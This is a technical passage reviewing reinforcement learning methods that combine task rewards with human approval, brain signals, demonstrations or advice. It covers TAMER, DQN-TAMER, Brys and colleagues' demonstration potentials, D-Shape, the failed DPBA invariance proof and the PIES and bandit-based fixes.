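Both sums use the same discount factor, which was 1 in Mountain Car. During learning, approval for later steps spreads back into the value of earlier ones. Action biasing corresponds to a discount factor of 0 for approval, which leaves only Ĥ for the current action. This supports TAMER's assumption that an agent should not add up approval over time, though Knox and colleagues thought a small discount factor might still help.

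A few of the sessions also produced faulty approval models. An agent that followed one of these models alone would have looped forever from certain starting positions. With action biasing, the task reward corrected this fault. Agents with faulty models averaged between −99 and −103 per episode, depending on when training started, while agents with sound models averaged between −98 and −104.

The 2012 paper tested action biasing and control sharing in simultaneous training on both tasks, again with one of the researchers as the trainer. Training began either in the first episode or later, after 20 episodes in Mountain Car and 25 in Cart Pole. Knox and Stone did only three runs per condition because each session took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in Cart Pole and, unlike a finished approval model, couldn't be reused for other runs.

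Both methods did better than Sarsa(λ) on average, although Knox and Stone acknowledged that they had too few runs for statistical significance. Control sharing with a late start on Cart Pole had the smallest lead relative to its standard error, but the agent still collected almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ).

Starting early gave the highest reward over the whole run. To test whether practice before a late start was wasted, Knox and Stone compared agents over equal numbers of episodes, counted from the moment training began. The agents that had practised first did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the other. Three runs per condition are too few to support Knox and Stone's description of this result as conclusive.

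### DQN-TAMER

By 2018, many researchers had replaced tables and weighted sums with neural networks. The best-known such method was the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined it with Deep TAMER. They trained one network on the task reward and another on the feedback, and the agent chose the action with the highest value of

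α_q Q(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)

This is action biasing with neural networks. Both weights started at 1, and the human weight α_h fell by 0.01% per step, so it halved about every 6,900 steps.

Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with DQN, Deep TAMER, and a DQN that added the trainer's feedback to its reward. The tasks were an 8 × 8 maze and Taxi, a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. A program simulated the trainer, giving +1 when the agent moved closer to its current target and −1 otherwise. In some tests the feedback was rare or arrived up to two steps late, and in others it stopped after 30 episodes.

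When feedback stopped, DQN-TAMER did best in both tasks. Deep TAMER stopped improving because it learns only from feedback, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the task reward. Feedback delay affected reward shaping most. In the maze, adding immediate feedback to the reward beat plain DQN, but the advantage disappeared when feedback was delayed.

DQN-TAMER credited late feedback to several recent steps, while the reward-shaping agent treated it as a response to the latest step. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from how they handled delay, rather than from using feedback to steer the choice of action. A reward-shaping agent with the same correction for delay might also have done well.

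The simulated trainer also lacked the habits that complicate real feedback, such as people's bias towards praise, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* points out. Arakawa and colleagues did include one demonstration with a real person, whose facial expressions taught a small robot car to get through a maze. A happy face counted as approval, and a negative expression, such as anger or sadness, counted as disapproval. The car learned the maze even though the software misread about 15% of the expressions.

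A survey published the following year, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, still described effective ways of combining the two signals as unexplored.

### Brain signals as an added reward

Recent systems have used human feedback both in the reward and in the choice of actions. GUIDE, as Ji and Chen describe it, adds live ratings to a sparse reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead combines a crowd's answers with the agent's policy when the agent chooses an action, and leaves the task reward unchanged. It asks the crowd only about the states and actions where the agent is most uncertain.

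Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested how much weight an added human reward should have. A simulated robot arm with seven joints learned to carry an object past obstacles to a goal. The human signal came from electrodes on the scalp, which pick up a characteristic response when people notice a mistake. A neural network estimated the probability p that an observer had perceived an error, and the arm received

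total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

This is reward shaping with a fixed weight. The task reward was sparse and covered only success and collisions.

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

Moderate weights helped, but a weight of 0.5 made the arm succeed less often than with no human signal. The success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of around 0.4, so the ranking of the middle weights is uncertain. Kim and colleagues also claim that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but in their figures collisions fell only at 0.3, and only slightly.

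They think a large weight amplifies noise in the brain signals and makes the arm too cautious, which would explain why it collided least at a weight of 0.5. Another possible reason is that the formula gives the arm a bonus on every step that looks free of errors, so the arm can collect reward by moving harmlessly without finishing the task.

The signals came from a public dataset of 12 people observing robot actions, not from people watching this arm learn, and Kim and colleagues don't explain how they matched a recording to the arm's latest move. At a weight of 0.3, the arm learned faster than with the sparse reward alone for nearly all 12 people. A related paper, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), reports that adding brain signals to a sparse reward worked about as well as a dense reward, which gives the arm feedback throughout the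 task. Both studies added the signals to the reward, so neither shows whether the signals would have helped more by steering the arm's choice of action.

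## Demonstrations as a shaping signal: Brys and colleagues on Cart Pole and Mario

Approval and brain signals both require a person to watch an agent act, but a demonstration can be recorded before training starts. Someone performs the task while a program records the action they take in each state. The simplest way to use the recording is imitation, where the agent copies the demonstrator and receives no reward. The agent then also copies the demonstrator's mistakes, and has to choose actions without an example in states the demonstrator never visited.

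In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) kept a task reward and used demonstrations only to guide exploration. They accepted that an informative reward is hard to write for a complex task, but argued that a designer can often write a very sparse one, which is nonzero only when the agent reaches the goal or can no longer complete the task. The demonstration replaces the hand-written bonus that would otherwise help the agent find this reward.

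### Turning a recording into a potential

The method gives a high potential to actions that the demonstrator took in similar states. To find the potential of action a in state s, the program looks through all the demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator chose a, and takes the highest similarity:

Φ(s,a) = max over s_d of exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d))

This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a peak of 1 at each demonstrated state. If the demonstrator never chose action a, its potential is 0 everywhere. Brys and colleagues rescaled every state variable to run from 0 to 1 and set Σ = σI, a constant times the identity matrix. The similarity is then exp(−d²/2σ), where d is the straight-line distance between the two states and σ controls how far a demonstrated state's influence extends.

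Suppose σ = 0.2 and the agent is at a distance of 0.4 from the nearest state in which the demonstrator took the same action. The potential is exp(−0.16/0.4) = 0.67. If the agent's next state and action exactly match a demonstrated pair, their potential is 1. With discount factor γ = 1, the bonus is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If the agent instead moves far from anything in the demonstration, it loses 0.67.

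The agent can add the usual bonus for potentials over actions, γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), to the task reward. It can also set its initial Q-values to the potential, Q₀(s,a) = Φ(s,a), so that the demonstration affects its first choice. Brys and colleagues also combined the two methods, because an agent can quickly lose the bias from its initial Q-values and the bonus helps to keep it.

### What a bad demonstration costs

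A potential-based bonus cancels out over a whole run, and experience gradually overwrites initial Q-values. A poor demonstration can therefore delay learning without changing which policy is optimal.

The delay can still be long. Suppose either of two actions ends the episode, and the demonstrator chose one worth 0 when the other was worth 0.5. If the Q-values start at 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the better one, and the learning rate is 0.1, each try of the demonstrated action reduces its Q-value by a tenth. That value approaches 0 but never reaches it, so a purely greedy agent never tries the better action. One random try of the better action raises its Q-value to 0.05, and the agent then switches once it has tried the demonstrated action 29 times in total.

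As with any potential over actions, the bonus is safe only if the agent adds the potential back to the learned Q-values when choosing actions. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020) stress this condition in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, but Brys and colleagues leave the correction out of their description of their method. An agent that uses the potential only to initialize its Q-values doesn't need this correction.

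### Human-Agent Transfer

Brys and colleagues compared their method with Human-Agent Transfer (HAT), which Taylor, Suay and Chernova introduced in 2011. HAT also combines demonstrations with a task reward, but it summarises the demonstrations first. A person performs the task, a learning program derives rules from the recording, and a reinforcement learning agent starts from those rules.

In this comparison, the rules came from C4.5, a standard algorithm that builds a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the pole is leaning to the right, and ends in an action. HAT set that action's initial Q-value to 1 and every other action's to 0. The agent then learned from the task reward.

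The tree makes a single set of rules from the whole recording, while the Gaussian potential uses each recorded step separately. The tree has little to generalise from when there are very few examples, but when there are many, occasional mistakes need not affect its rules.

### Cart Pole: short demonstrations and long ones

Brys and colleagues tested four agents in each task. One learned from the task reward alone, one used the Gaussian potential, one used HAT, and one simply followed the decision tree. For each kind of demonstration, they recorded ten examples and used each in ten runs, for 100 trials per condition.

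The first task was Cart Pole, which Knox and Stone had also used, and in which the only actions are pushes to the left or right. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learning agent, not a person. It had already learned a near-optimal policy and made 5% of its moves at random. The shaping agent used σ = 0.2 and combined the bonus with the initial Q-values.

With a 128-step demonstration, the shaping agent learned much faster than the agent without one. HAT did worse than shaping because 128 steps were too few for its decision tree to capture the demonstrator's policy.

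Brys and colleagues then varied the length of the demonstrations from 1 step to 4,096. Shaping reached near-optimal policies with demonstrations orders of magnitude shorter than imitation needed. They remark that two steps are enough to demonstrate an optimal Cart Pole policy. The formula helps explain why so few steps can be useful. If the two steps contain one push in each direction, the agent initially favours whichever push the demonstrator made in the more similar state, so it starts with a rule for every state.

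With the longest demonstrations, HAT and plain imitation both beat shaping. Brys and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's random moves, about 205 in a 4,096-step demonstration. The decision tree smooths these out, while the potential preserves every one. Because the potential uses only the nearest example of each action, one mistaken push to the left can give that action a potential close to 1, even when 19 similar examples push right. Both actions then look equally good, and the demonstration offers no guidance. Shaping therefore did worse relative to the other methods as the data grew, which is a serious weakness for anyone with plenty of recordings.

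### Mario: four demonstrators

The second task was a public version of Super Mario Bros, in which the agent scores points for finishing a level and finding coins and loses them for getting hurt. It has 12 actions, each a combination of a direction, jumping or not, and running or not. Each demonstration was a single run through the game by one of four demonstrators:

| Demonstrator | Average points |
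|---|---|
| Poorly trained reinforcement learning agent | 962 |
| Hand-coded agent that always goes right, sometimes jumping or running | 1,250 |
| Person | 1,924 |
| Near-optimal reinforcement learning agent | 2,619 |

With a demonstration from the weakest of the four demonstrators, shaping learned much faster than reinforcement learning alone. HAT did slightly better than reinforcement learning alone at the start, but was then statistically indistinguishable from it. Across all four demonstrators, shaping learned faster than the other methods and performed at least as well after 1,000 episodes.

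Plain imitation did worst with the human demonstrations and best with those of the hand-coded agent, although the person had scored far more points. A consistent policy is easier to imitate than an inconsistent one, even if it scores lower. Brys and colleagues note that people react more slowly than programs and often pause to assess the situation. The learning agent's limited state probably made the human demonstrations seem even less consistent. It included only the nearest enemy's position and four facts about Mario, such as whether he could jump, whereas a person also reacts to gaps and walls. Two moments that called for different actions could therefore have the same state.

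The Mario agent used the potential only to set its initial Q-values, because Brys and colleagues found that adding the bonus was less effective. They did not publish those results, and cautioned that the agent's incomplete view of the game could cause abnormal behaviour. The study's only human demonstrations were for Mario, so they are evidence for initialising Q-values from a recording, not for adding a shaping reward. This fits Knox and Stone's finding that approval worked better when it influenced the choice of action directly.

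Brys and colleagues chose the method's settings by hand after preliminary experiments, with σ = 0.2 in Cart Pole and 0.5 in Mario, and warned that the method still required tuning. They hoped an agent could avoid this tuning by learning with several differently configured potentials in parallel.

### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

Potentials can also come from a summary of what the demonstrator seemed to be aiming for. Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Theirs was a weighted sum of features of the state:

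R_IRL(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

The algorithm fits the weights so that behaviour like the demonstrator's scores highly. Suay and colleagues kept the task reward as the agent's objective and used the inferred reward for shaping. In their static version, the potential is the inferred reward itself, Φ(s) = R_IRL(s).

In the dynamic version, the agent learns a second set of Q-values from the negative of the inferred reward and uses them as a changing potential. Once these Q-values converge, the bonus for each step equals the inferred reward. Other researchers later disproved the policy-invariance guarantee that Suay and colleagues claimed for this scheme.

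They compared both versions with HAT, Brys and colleagues' method, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations, in a maze and in Mario. In the maze, the agent lost 1 point for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall. One of the researchers provided ten demonstrations that avoided the walls but took indirect routes. The Mario agent used a more detailed state representation than before, with 27 variables, and played randomly generated levels.

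| Method | Maze: total reward, 150 episodes | Mario: total points, 20,000 episodes | Mario: episodes to overtake the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −151,526 | 20.1 million | 11,000 |
| HAT | −150,141 | 13.3 million | Never |
| Gaussian potential | −159,635 | 22.3 million | 12,000 |
| Inferred reward, static | −93,592 | 22.3 million | 10,000 |
| Inferred reward, dynamic | About −114,000 | 25.7 million | 4,000 |

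In the maze, the Gaussian potential did slightly worse than learning without demonstrations (p = 0.022). Its first episodes were good, but performance then fell as the agent explored. HAT followed the same pattern. Suay and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty for each step, which makes untried actions look better, as Knox and Stone had found with optimistic initial Q-values.

The static version had the opposite pattern. It had the worst first episode, at −7,973, but overtook the demonstrator after 90 episodes, compared with 110 for the agent without demonstrations. By the last episode, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant.

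In Mario, the agent using the Gaussian potential collected more points over the whole run than the agent learning without demonstrations, but it ended at an average of 1,268 points per episode, against 1,410 without demonstrations and 1,224 for the person. The potential may have kept the agent close to the person's level for longer, although the final difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Only Suay and colleagues' dynamic version had a clear advantage in Mario. They state that their static version collected significantly more reward than every other agent except the dynamic one, but their own test showed no significant difference between it and the Gaussian potential (p = 0.98).

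They also shortened the ten demonstrations from 953 observations each to 500 and 100. The dynamic agent collected less reward over the run with the shorter recordings, but its final performance did not differ significantly. It learned more slowly with less information but eventually compensated by learning from the task reward.

### Neural networks as potentials

The Gaussian formula works for a few state variables and a short list of actions. A robot arm has many state variables, and its speed and direction vary continuously, so its action almost never exactly matches a demonstrated one. Wu and colleagues replaced the formula with neural networks trained on the demonstrations.

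Their first version estimates the probability density p(s,a) of a state and action under the demonstrations and uses the potential c log(p(s,a) + ε), where c sets the strength of the advice and the small number ε keeps the logarithm finite. When ε is close to zero, an action ten times as probable as another has a potential about 2.3c higher. The second version trains two networks against each other. One produces fake state-action pairs, and the other learns to score real pairs higher than fake ones. That score is the potential. Both versions add the potential back when the agent improves its policy.

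A simulated robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole or carry an object to a target, with a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise. An agent using reinforcement learning alone never reached the goal, while one that only imitated the demonstrations succeeded from some starting positions. Agents with either kind of potential learned the tasks, although one of five runs with the second kind failed to converge.

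Wu and colleagues then used deliberately bad demonstrations in a simplified peg task, including some that lifted the peg far too high. Agents with the learned potentials still found the optimal policy. A competing method, which added an imitation penalty to its objective, learned a worse policy when the penalty had too much weight.

They also tested the second version on a real arm, with a scripted demonstration instead of a human one. They reduced the penalty for holding the peg above the hole from 1 to 0.5 per step, which brought back some hand-written shaping. The arm learned a good policy after about 200 episodes, but did worse afterwards as it tried to take a straighter path and hit the holder more often. Wu and colleagues suggested penalising contact, which would require another hand-written term.

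### D-Shape: one demonstration without actions

A video or position log may show where a demonstrator went without recording the actions. Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, which they first released in 2022, use one such recording as a series of moving targets. At each time step, the agent's target g is the demonstrator's next state, and the potential is minus the distance to it:

Φ(s,g) = −d(s,g)

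If the agent is two cells from its current target and, after a step, one cell from the next target, its bonus with γ = 1 is −1 − (−2) = 1. The target is part of the agent's state, so the potential can depend on it without violating the conditions of the shaping theorem. D-Shape also relabels past steps as if places the agent happened to reach had been its targets, so the agent practices reaching targets even when it has strayed from the demonstration.

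Wang and colleagues tested D-Shape on empty grids of up to 30 × 30 cells, where the agent received a reward of −1 per step until it reached the far corner. With an optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and several other methods, including one that used a modified version of Brys and colleagues' potential. It also found the optimal policy when the demonstration stopped as many as 12 cells from the goal.

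One of their comparisons tests the value of the potential form by giving a simpler agent the distance to the demonstrator's next state as a direct penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, this agent also learned the optimal policy, though more slowly. With a weight of 25 and a poor demonstration, its performance moved away from the optimum as training continued, because the penalty had changed which policy was best.

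When Wang and colleagues removed parts of D-Shape, they found that potential-based shaping accounted for much of the improvement and relabelling for the rest. But distance on an empty grid is an almost ideal potential, since no walls force the agent to move away from its target. The experiments don't show whether D-Shape would work as well with obstacles, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't improve learning if the potential doesn't help.

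### Why making the potential larger may not help

If a demonstration has too little influence, a designer might multiply its potential by a larger number. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko show why this has limited use when episodes end at a goal. Their analysis looks at the agent's first update, when every Q-value still equals the same number, Q_init. An action becomes more attractive after the agent tries it only if

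task reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, γ = 0.95 and Q_init = 0. For a step toward the goal that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.6, the left-hand side is −1 + 0.57 − 0.5 = −0.93, so the agent initially learns to avoid that step. Multiplying the potential by 20 raises the left-hand side to 0.4. But the potential must be zero at the goal, so entering the goal from a state with a scaled potential of 18 gives −1 − 18 = −19. The scaled potential therefore encourages the agent to approach the goal but, at first, strongly discourages it from entering.

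Müller and Kudenko instead add the same constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode. In this example the constant is −20, which raises the reward for every ordinary step by 20 − 19 = 1 and cancels the step cost. The good step now gives 0.07, and the reverse step gives −0.125.

As a side effect, the shift gives the agent a bonus of about 19 when an episode ends from a potential of about −19, even if the agent has merely run out of time. In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step, some agents learned quickly, while others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. In Mountain Car, the shift that cancelled the step penalty gave the best results. When γ = 1, as in Brys and colleagues' Cart Pole experiment, adding a constant to the potential has no effect on ordinary steps because it cancels out of the bonus.

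Müller and Kudenko also show that, with discounting, a positive, continuous potential can penalise small improvements. With γ = 0.9, an agent at a potential of 0.8 receives a positive bonus only if the next potential is above 0.89. The Gaussian potential never exceeds 1, so an agent that follows a demonstration perfectly receives a bonus of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on every step. This might be one reason the bonus helped less in Mario, where γ was 0.9, than in Cart Pole, where it was 1.

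### How much hand design remains

With a demonstration, the designer doesn't have to write a formula for progress but still has to define similarity. In the Mario experiment, the Gaussian gave every state variable equal weight. If two states differed only in whether Mario could shoot fireballs, their similarity was exp(−1), or about 0.37. Moving an enemy by one cell in the 21-cell window reduced the similarity by less than 0.01, although that move could determine whether Mario got hurt. The formula also treated running right and running right while jumping as completely different actions. Brys and colleagues suggested learning the distance measure from data but did not try it.

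Wang and colleagues had to redesign the measure for their grids. They removed the actions, replaced straight-line distance with the number of horizontal and vertical moves, and searched for new settings. They chose σ = 10, which is 50 times the Cart Pole value, though the two are hard to compare because distance is calculated differently.

The later methods move some of these decisions elsewhere:

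| Method | What the program fits to the demonstrations | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Brys and colleagues | Nothing; it compares states with the recording | State variables and their scaling, σ, size of the potential, how to use it |
| Suay and colleagues | Weights of an inferred reward | Features of the reward, size of the bonus |
| Wu and colleagues | A neural network | How sharply the potential peaks near the data, size of the potential |
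| Wang and colleagues | Nothing; it follows the recorded states in order | Distance measure |

Recent work automates more of the design of the potential. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) searches for both the form of a potential and its parameters, using a few robot demonstrations, and includes a proof of policy invariance. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds its potential from a model's judgements about pairs of images instead of demonstrations. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) applies Brys and colleagues' idea to finance, using experts' formulas as demonstrations for an agent that searches for predictive formulas.

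Potential-based shaping keeps its guarantee even when the true potentials are unknown, since knowing them affects only how fast the agent learns. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains language models to navigate websites, nevertheless argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in large problems because the true potentials are unknown. It therefore uses progress signals that may not satisfy the theorem.

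## Arbitrary human advice and a guarantee that failed

People often give advice as a rule about actions, such as "push the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning". Such a rule is awkward to express as a potential over actions because, as in the corridor example, a high potential can lower the learned Q-value of the recommended action, so the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses. The adviser would rather specify a reward of +1 for following the rule and have the agent receive exactly that.

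*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method that accepts any reward function as advice and was supposed to preserve policy invariance. The method became known as dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA).

### A potential learned from the advice

Let R_adv(s,a) be the reward that the adviser would like to add. DPBA looks for a potential whose bonus equals this reward:

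γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = R_adv(s,a)

Rearranging gives Φ(s,a) = −R_adv(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′). Q-values satisfy the same equation when the reward is −R_adv, so the agent can learn Φ as a second set of Q-values while it learns the task. After each step, it makes the correction

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β[−R_adv(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)]

where β is a learning rate. It then adds the bonus γΦₜ₊₁(s′,a′) − Φₜ(s,a) to the task reward, using the newer potential for the state it enters and the older one for the state it leaves.

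For example, suppose the adviser gives 1 for each of the last two steps before a goal, and γ = 0.9. The potential settles at −1 for the last step and at −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 for the step before it. The bonus for the earlier step is then 0.9 × (−1) + 1.9 = 1, as the adviser wanted.

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the learned Q-values would differ from the original ones only by the initial potential, Φ₀(s,a). If Φ starts at zero everywhere, the difference disappears, and the agent can choose the action with the highest learned Q-value.

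They first tested DPBA in a 20 × 20 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner and advice worth 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse with training because it found a loop that gave more reward than reaching the goal. The DPBA agent learned much faster than an agent without advice.

In Cart Pole, the advice gave 0.1 for pushing in the direction of the pole's lean. An episode ended when the pole fell or after 10,000 steps, and each run lasted 100 episodes. These are the average numbers of steps that the agents kept the pole up:

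| Method | Whole run, best γ | Last ten episodes, best γ | Last ten episodes, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3,122 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice as a plain bonus | 6,821 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used directly as a potential | 3,963 | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 8,292 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| DPBA | 9,181 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

DPBA did best with a discount factor of 0.4, while the other three shaped agents did best with 0.99. The plain bonus did little harm here because an agent that loops to collect it also keeps the pole up.

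In both tasks, the advice was a short formula that favored helpful actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not test misleading advice and left advice from real people, which may be inconsistent, to future work.

### The step of the proof that fails

We can see a problem with the claim without checking the proof. Once Φ has settled, the bonus equals the advice on average, so the agent learns from the task reward plus the advice, the same sum that made the other grid-world agent go in loops. The DPBA agent may have avoided looping within its 100 episodes because the bonus doesn't match the advice until Φ settles.

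In 2020, Paniz Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan herself, identified the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The original proof adds up the discounted bonuses from the first step of training. As in any telescoping sum, the middle terms cancel, and −Φ₀(s₀,a₀) remains. The proof then applies this result to every state and action. But it holds only for the first pair that the agent visits. If the agent visits a state at a later time t, the sum starts there and leaves −Φₜ(s,a), so

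learned Q(s,a) = original Q(s,a) − Φₜ(s,a)

Setting Φ₀ to zero doesn't remove this term, because the potential changes as soon as learning begins. If the changing potential depended only on the state, the term would be the same for every action and wouldn't affect which one the agent chooses. Advice about actions makes the term differ between actions, so it can affect that choice.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a grid of 2 × 2 cells. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, the discount factor was 0.3, and a bad adviser rewarded each move away from the goal with 1. Suppose the agent is next to the goal and its current policy is to walk straight in. If it steps away instead, it needs two more moves to reach the goal, so the original Q-value of stepping away is 0.3² = 0.09.

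| | Enter the goal | Step away |
|---|---|---|
| Original Q-value | 1 | 0.09 |
| Current potential Φₜ | 0 | −1 |
| Learned Q-value | 1 | 1.09 |
| Learned Q-value plus Φₜ | 1 | 0.09 |

A greedy DPBA agent steps away because 1.09 is higher than 1. In the experiment, DPBA did not converge to the optimal policy, averaged over 50 runs. The agents initially acted at random 10% of the time, and raising this to 30% or 50% didn't help.

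### Why the corrected version is slow

The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to add the current potential back when choosing an action. With this correction, the agent found the optimal policy despite the bad advice. But when Behboudian and colleagues switched to good advice, which rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice.

The cause is a delay between the bonus and the correction. Suppose all values start at zero, the advice for an action is +1, and β = 0.1. When the agent first tries the action, the potentials are still zero, so the agent receives no bonus and the action's learned Q-value stays at zero. The action's potential then falls to −0.1. At the next choice, the corrected sum is −0.1 for the recommended action and 0 for any untried one, so a greedy agent avoids the recommended action.

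DPBA speeds up learning with good advice but can teach the wrong policy if the advice is bad. Correcting DPBA restores the guarantee but removes the speedup.

### Policy invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and Φ from the negated advice, as before. It combines them only when it chooses an action, by taking the one with the highest value of

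Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

The minus sign turns the negated advice back into advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. If C = 5, the advice has no influence from the sixth episode onwards.

For an agent next to the goal with the same bad adviser, the choice depends on the weight:

| Weight ξ | Enter the goal | Step away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.09 | Step away |
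| 0.5 | 1 | 0.59 | Enter the goal |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | Enter the goal |

At full weight, the agent makes the same mistake as the DPBA agent, but its Q-values remain correct estimates of the task reward, so the mistake disappears as the weight falls. This example assumes that the agent has already learned the goal's value. Before it first reaches the goal, both Q-values are zero and any positive weight favours stepping away, so bad advice can also delay the agent's discovery of the reward that would show the advice is bad.

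PIES resembles action biasing, except that Φ adds up advice over future steps, while action biasing uses the predicted approval for one action. Behboudian and colleagues consider their approach more general but did not compare the two experimentally. Knox and colleagues had found that performance collapsed when approval spread through the Q-values, although in their case the approval was part of the reward.

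The guarantee applies only once the weight on the advice is zero. From then on, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner with some past experience, and it converges whenever an ordinary learner would. Before then, the advice can make it behave arbitrarily badly.

In the small grid, PIES found the optimal policy even with the bad adviser, and with the good adviser it learned slightly faster than the unadvised agent. The benefit of good advice was clearer in the 20 × 20 grid and in a version of Cart Pole with episodes of up to 200 steps, where PIES also beat corrected DPBA. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice only in the four-cell grid.

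They also chose C according to the quality of the advice, using C = 5 for the bad adviser and C = 50 for the good one in the small grid. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. A slow schedule prolongs the damage from bad advice, and a fast one discards good advice too soon.

### Deciding from results when to drop the advice

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaced the schedule with a choice. At the start of each episode, the agent decides whether to follow its own Q-values or the advice, and it then records the return. This is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

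Standard bandit methods assume that each option's average reward stays the same, but here the agent's own policy starts badly and improves with practice. Satsangi and Behboudian illustrated the difficulty with two artificial options. One had a constant average reward of 0.5, like mediocre advice, and the other started at 0 and rose by 0.01 with each use, up to a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.95, the second option is better in the long run but needs about 50 tries to catch up, and an ε-greedy player stayed with the first.

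They proposed three rules for the choice:

- Lazy PIES picks between the two at random until the average return from the advice falls below that from the agent's own policy, and then drops the advice for good.
- Racing PIES also picks at random, but drops the advice only when an optimistic estimate of its future returns is below a pessimistic estimate for the agent's own policy.
- UCB-PIES always picks the option with the higher optimistic estimate (UCB stands for upper confidence bound).

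The optimistic estimates come from small neural networks that predict future returns from past ones. Satsangi and Behboudian restricted the networks' weights so that the predicted return could never fall with practice. Each option's estimate also includes a margin that shrinks as the agent tries that option more often. In the artificial problem, UCB-PIES settled on the better option at all four ceilings they tried, between 0.05 and 0.95.

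They then used a 20 × 20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step. One adviser led the agent to a nearer exit worth only 5. The ε-greedy rule kept following this adviser, but racing PIES and UCB-PIES recovered the optimal policy. UCB-PIES did so almost as quickly as an agent without advice. All three new rules learned faster with good advice and recovered from advice that pointed directly away from the goal. In Cart Pole, where the advice came from a trained neural network, all three beat the unadvised agent, and UCB-PIES was the fastest. UCB-PIES also needed fewer episodes than an unadvised agent to learn the video game Pong.

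These experiments did not include PIES with a fixed schedule, so they don't show how much the adaptive choice improves on it. Racing PIES and UCB-PIES assume that following the advice doesn't change the returns from the agent's own policy. But the agent learns from the episodes in which it follows advice, which is why good advice speeds up its learning. As in the 2015 and 2020 papers, no live person gave the advice.

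### Which guarantees stand in 2026

Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey of dynamic reward shaping sorts methods into five classes by the strongest guarantee that still holds. It moves DPBA from the highest class, for methods that exactly preserve the optimal policies, to the lowest, for methods with only empirical support. PIES is in the second class because it recovers the original solution in the limit, though Bahrpeyma considers it a way to guide the agent's choices rather than reward shaping. The survey is a single-author preprint, and Bahrpeyma doesn't claim that it covers the whole field.

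DPBA's failure doesn't undermine Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result for potentials over states that change with time. As with fixed potentials, the values must stay bounded in tasks that never end, and designers usually set them to zero where an episode ends. Bahrpeyma lists two further conditions:

- Each bonus must use the potential at the time the agent leaves one state and the potential at the time it arrives in the next.
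- The potential must depend only on time or on information that the description of the state includes.

The last condition is hard to meet when the potential comes from the agent's own changing estimates. Bahrpeyma warns that such a potential does not guarantee invariance in the original task. The survey still puts a method that uses the agent's current value estimates as its potential in the highest class. It explains that the label covers only the form of the bonus, not the procedure that learns the potential or its use with neural networks.

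A weight that shrinks over time can also break the guarantee, even if the potential underneath is fixed. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back, while the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first step. If the designer multiplies each bonus by the current weight, the agent gains 10 and then loses 5, so the round trip earns 5. The designer should apply the weight to the potentials instead:

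F = γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s)

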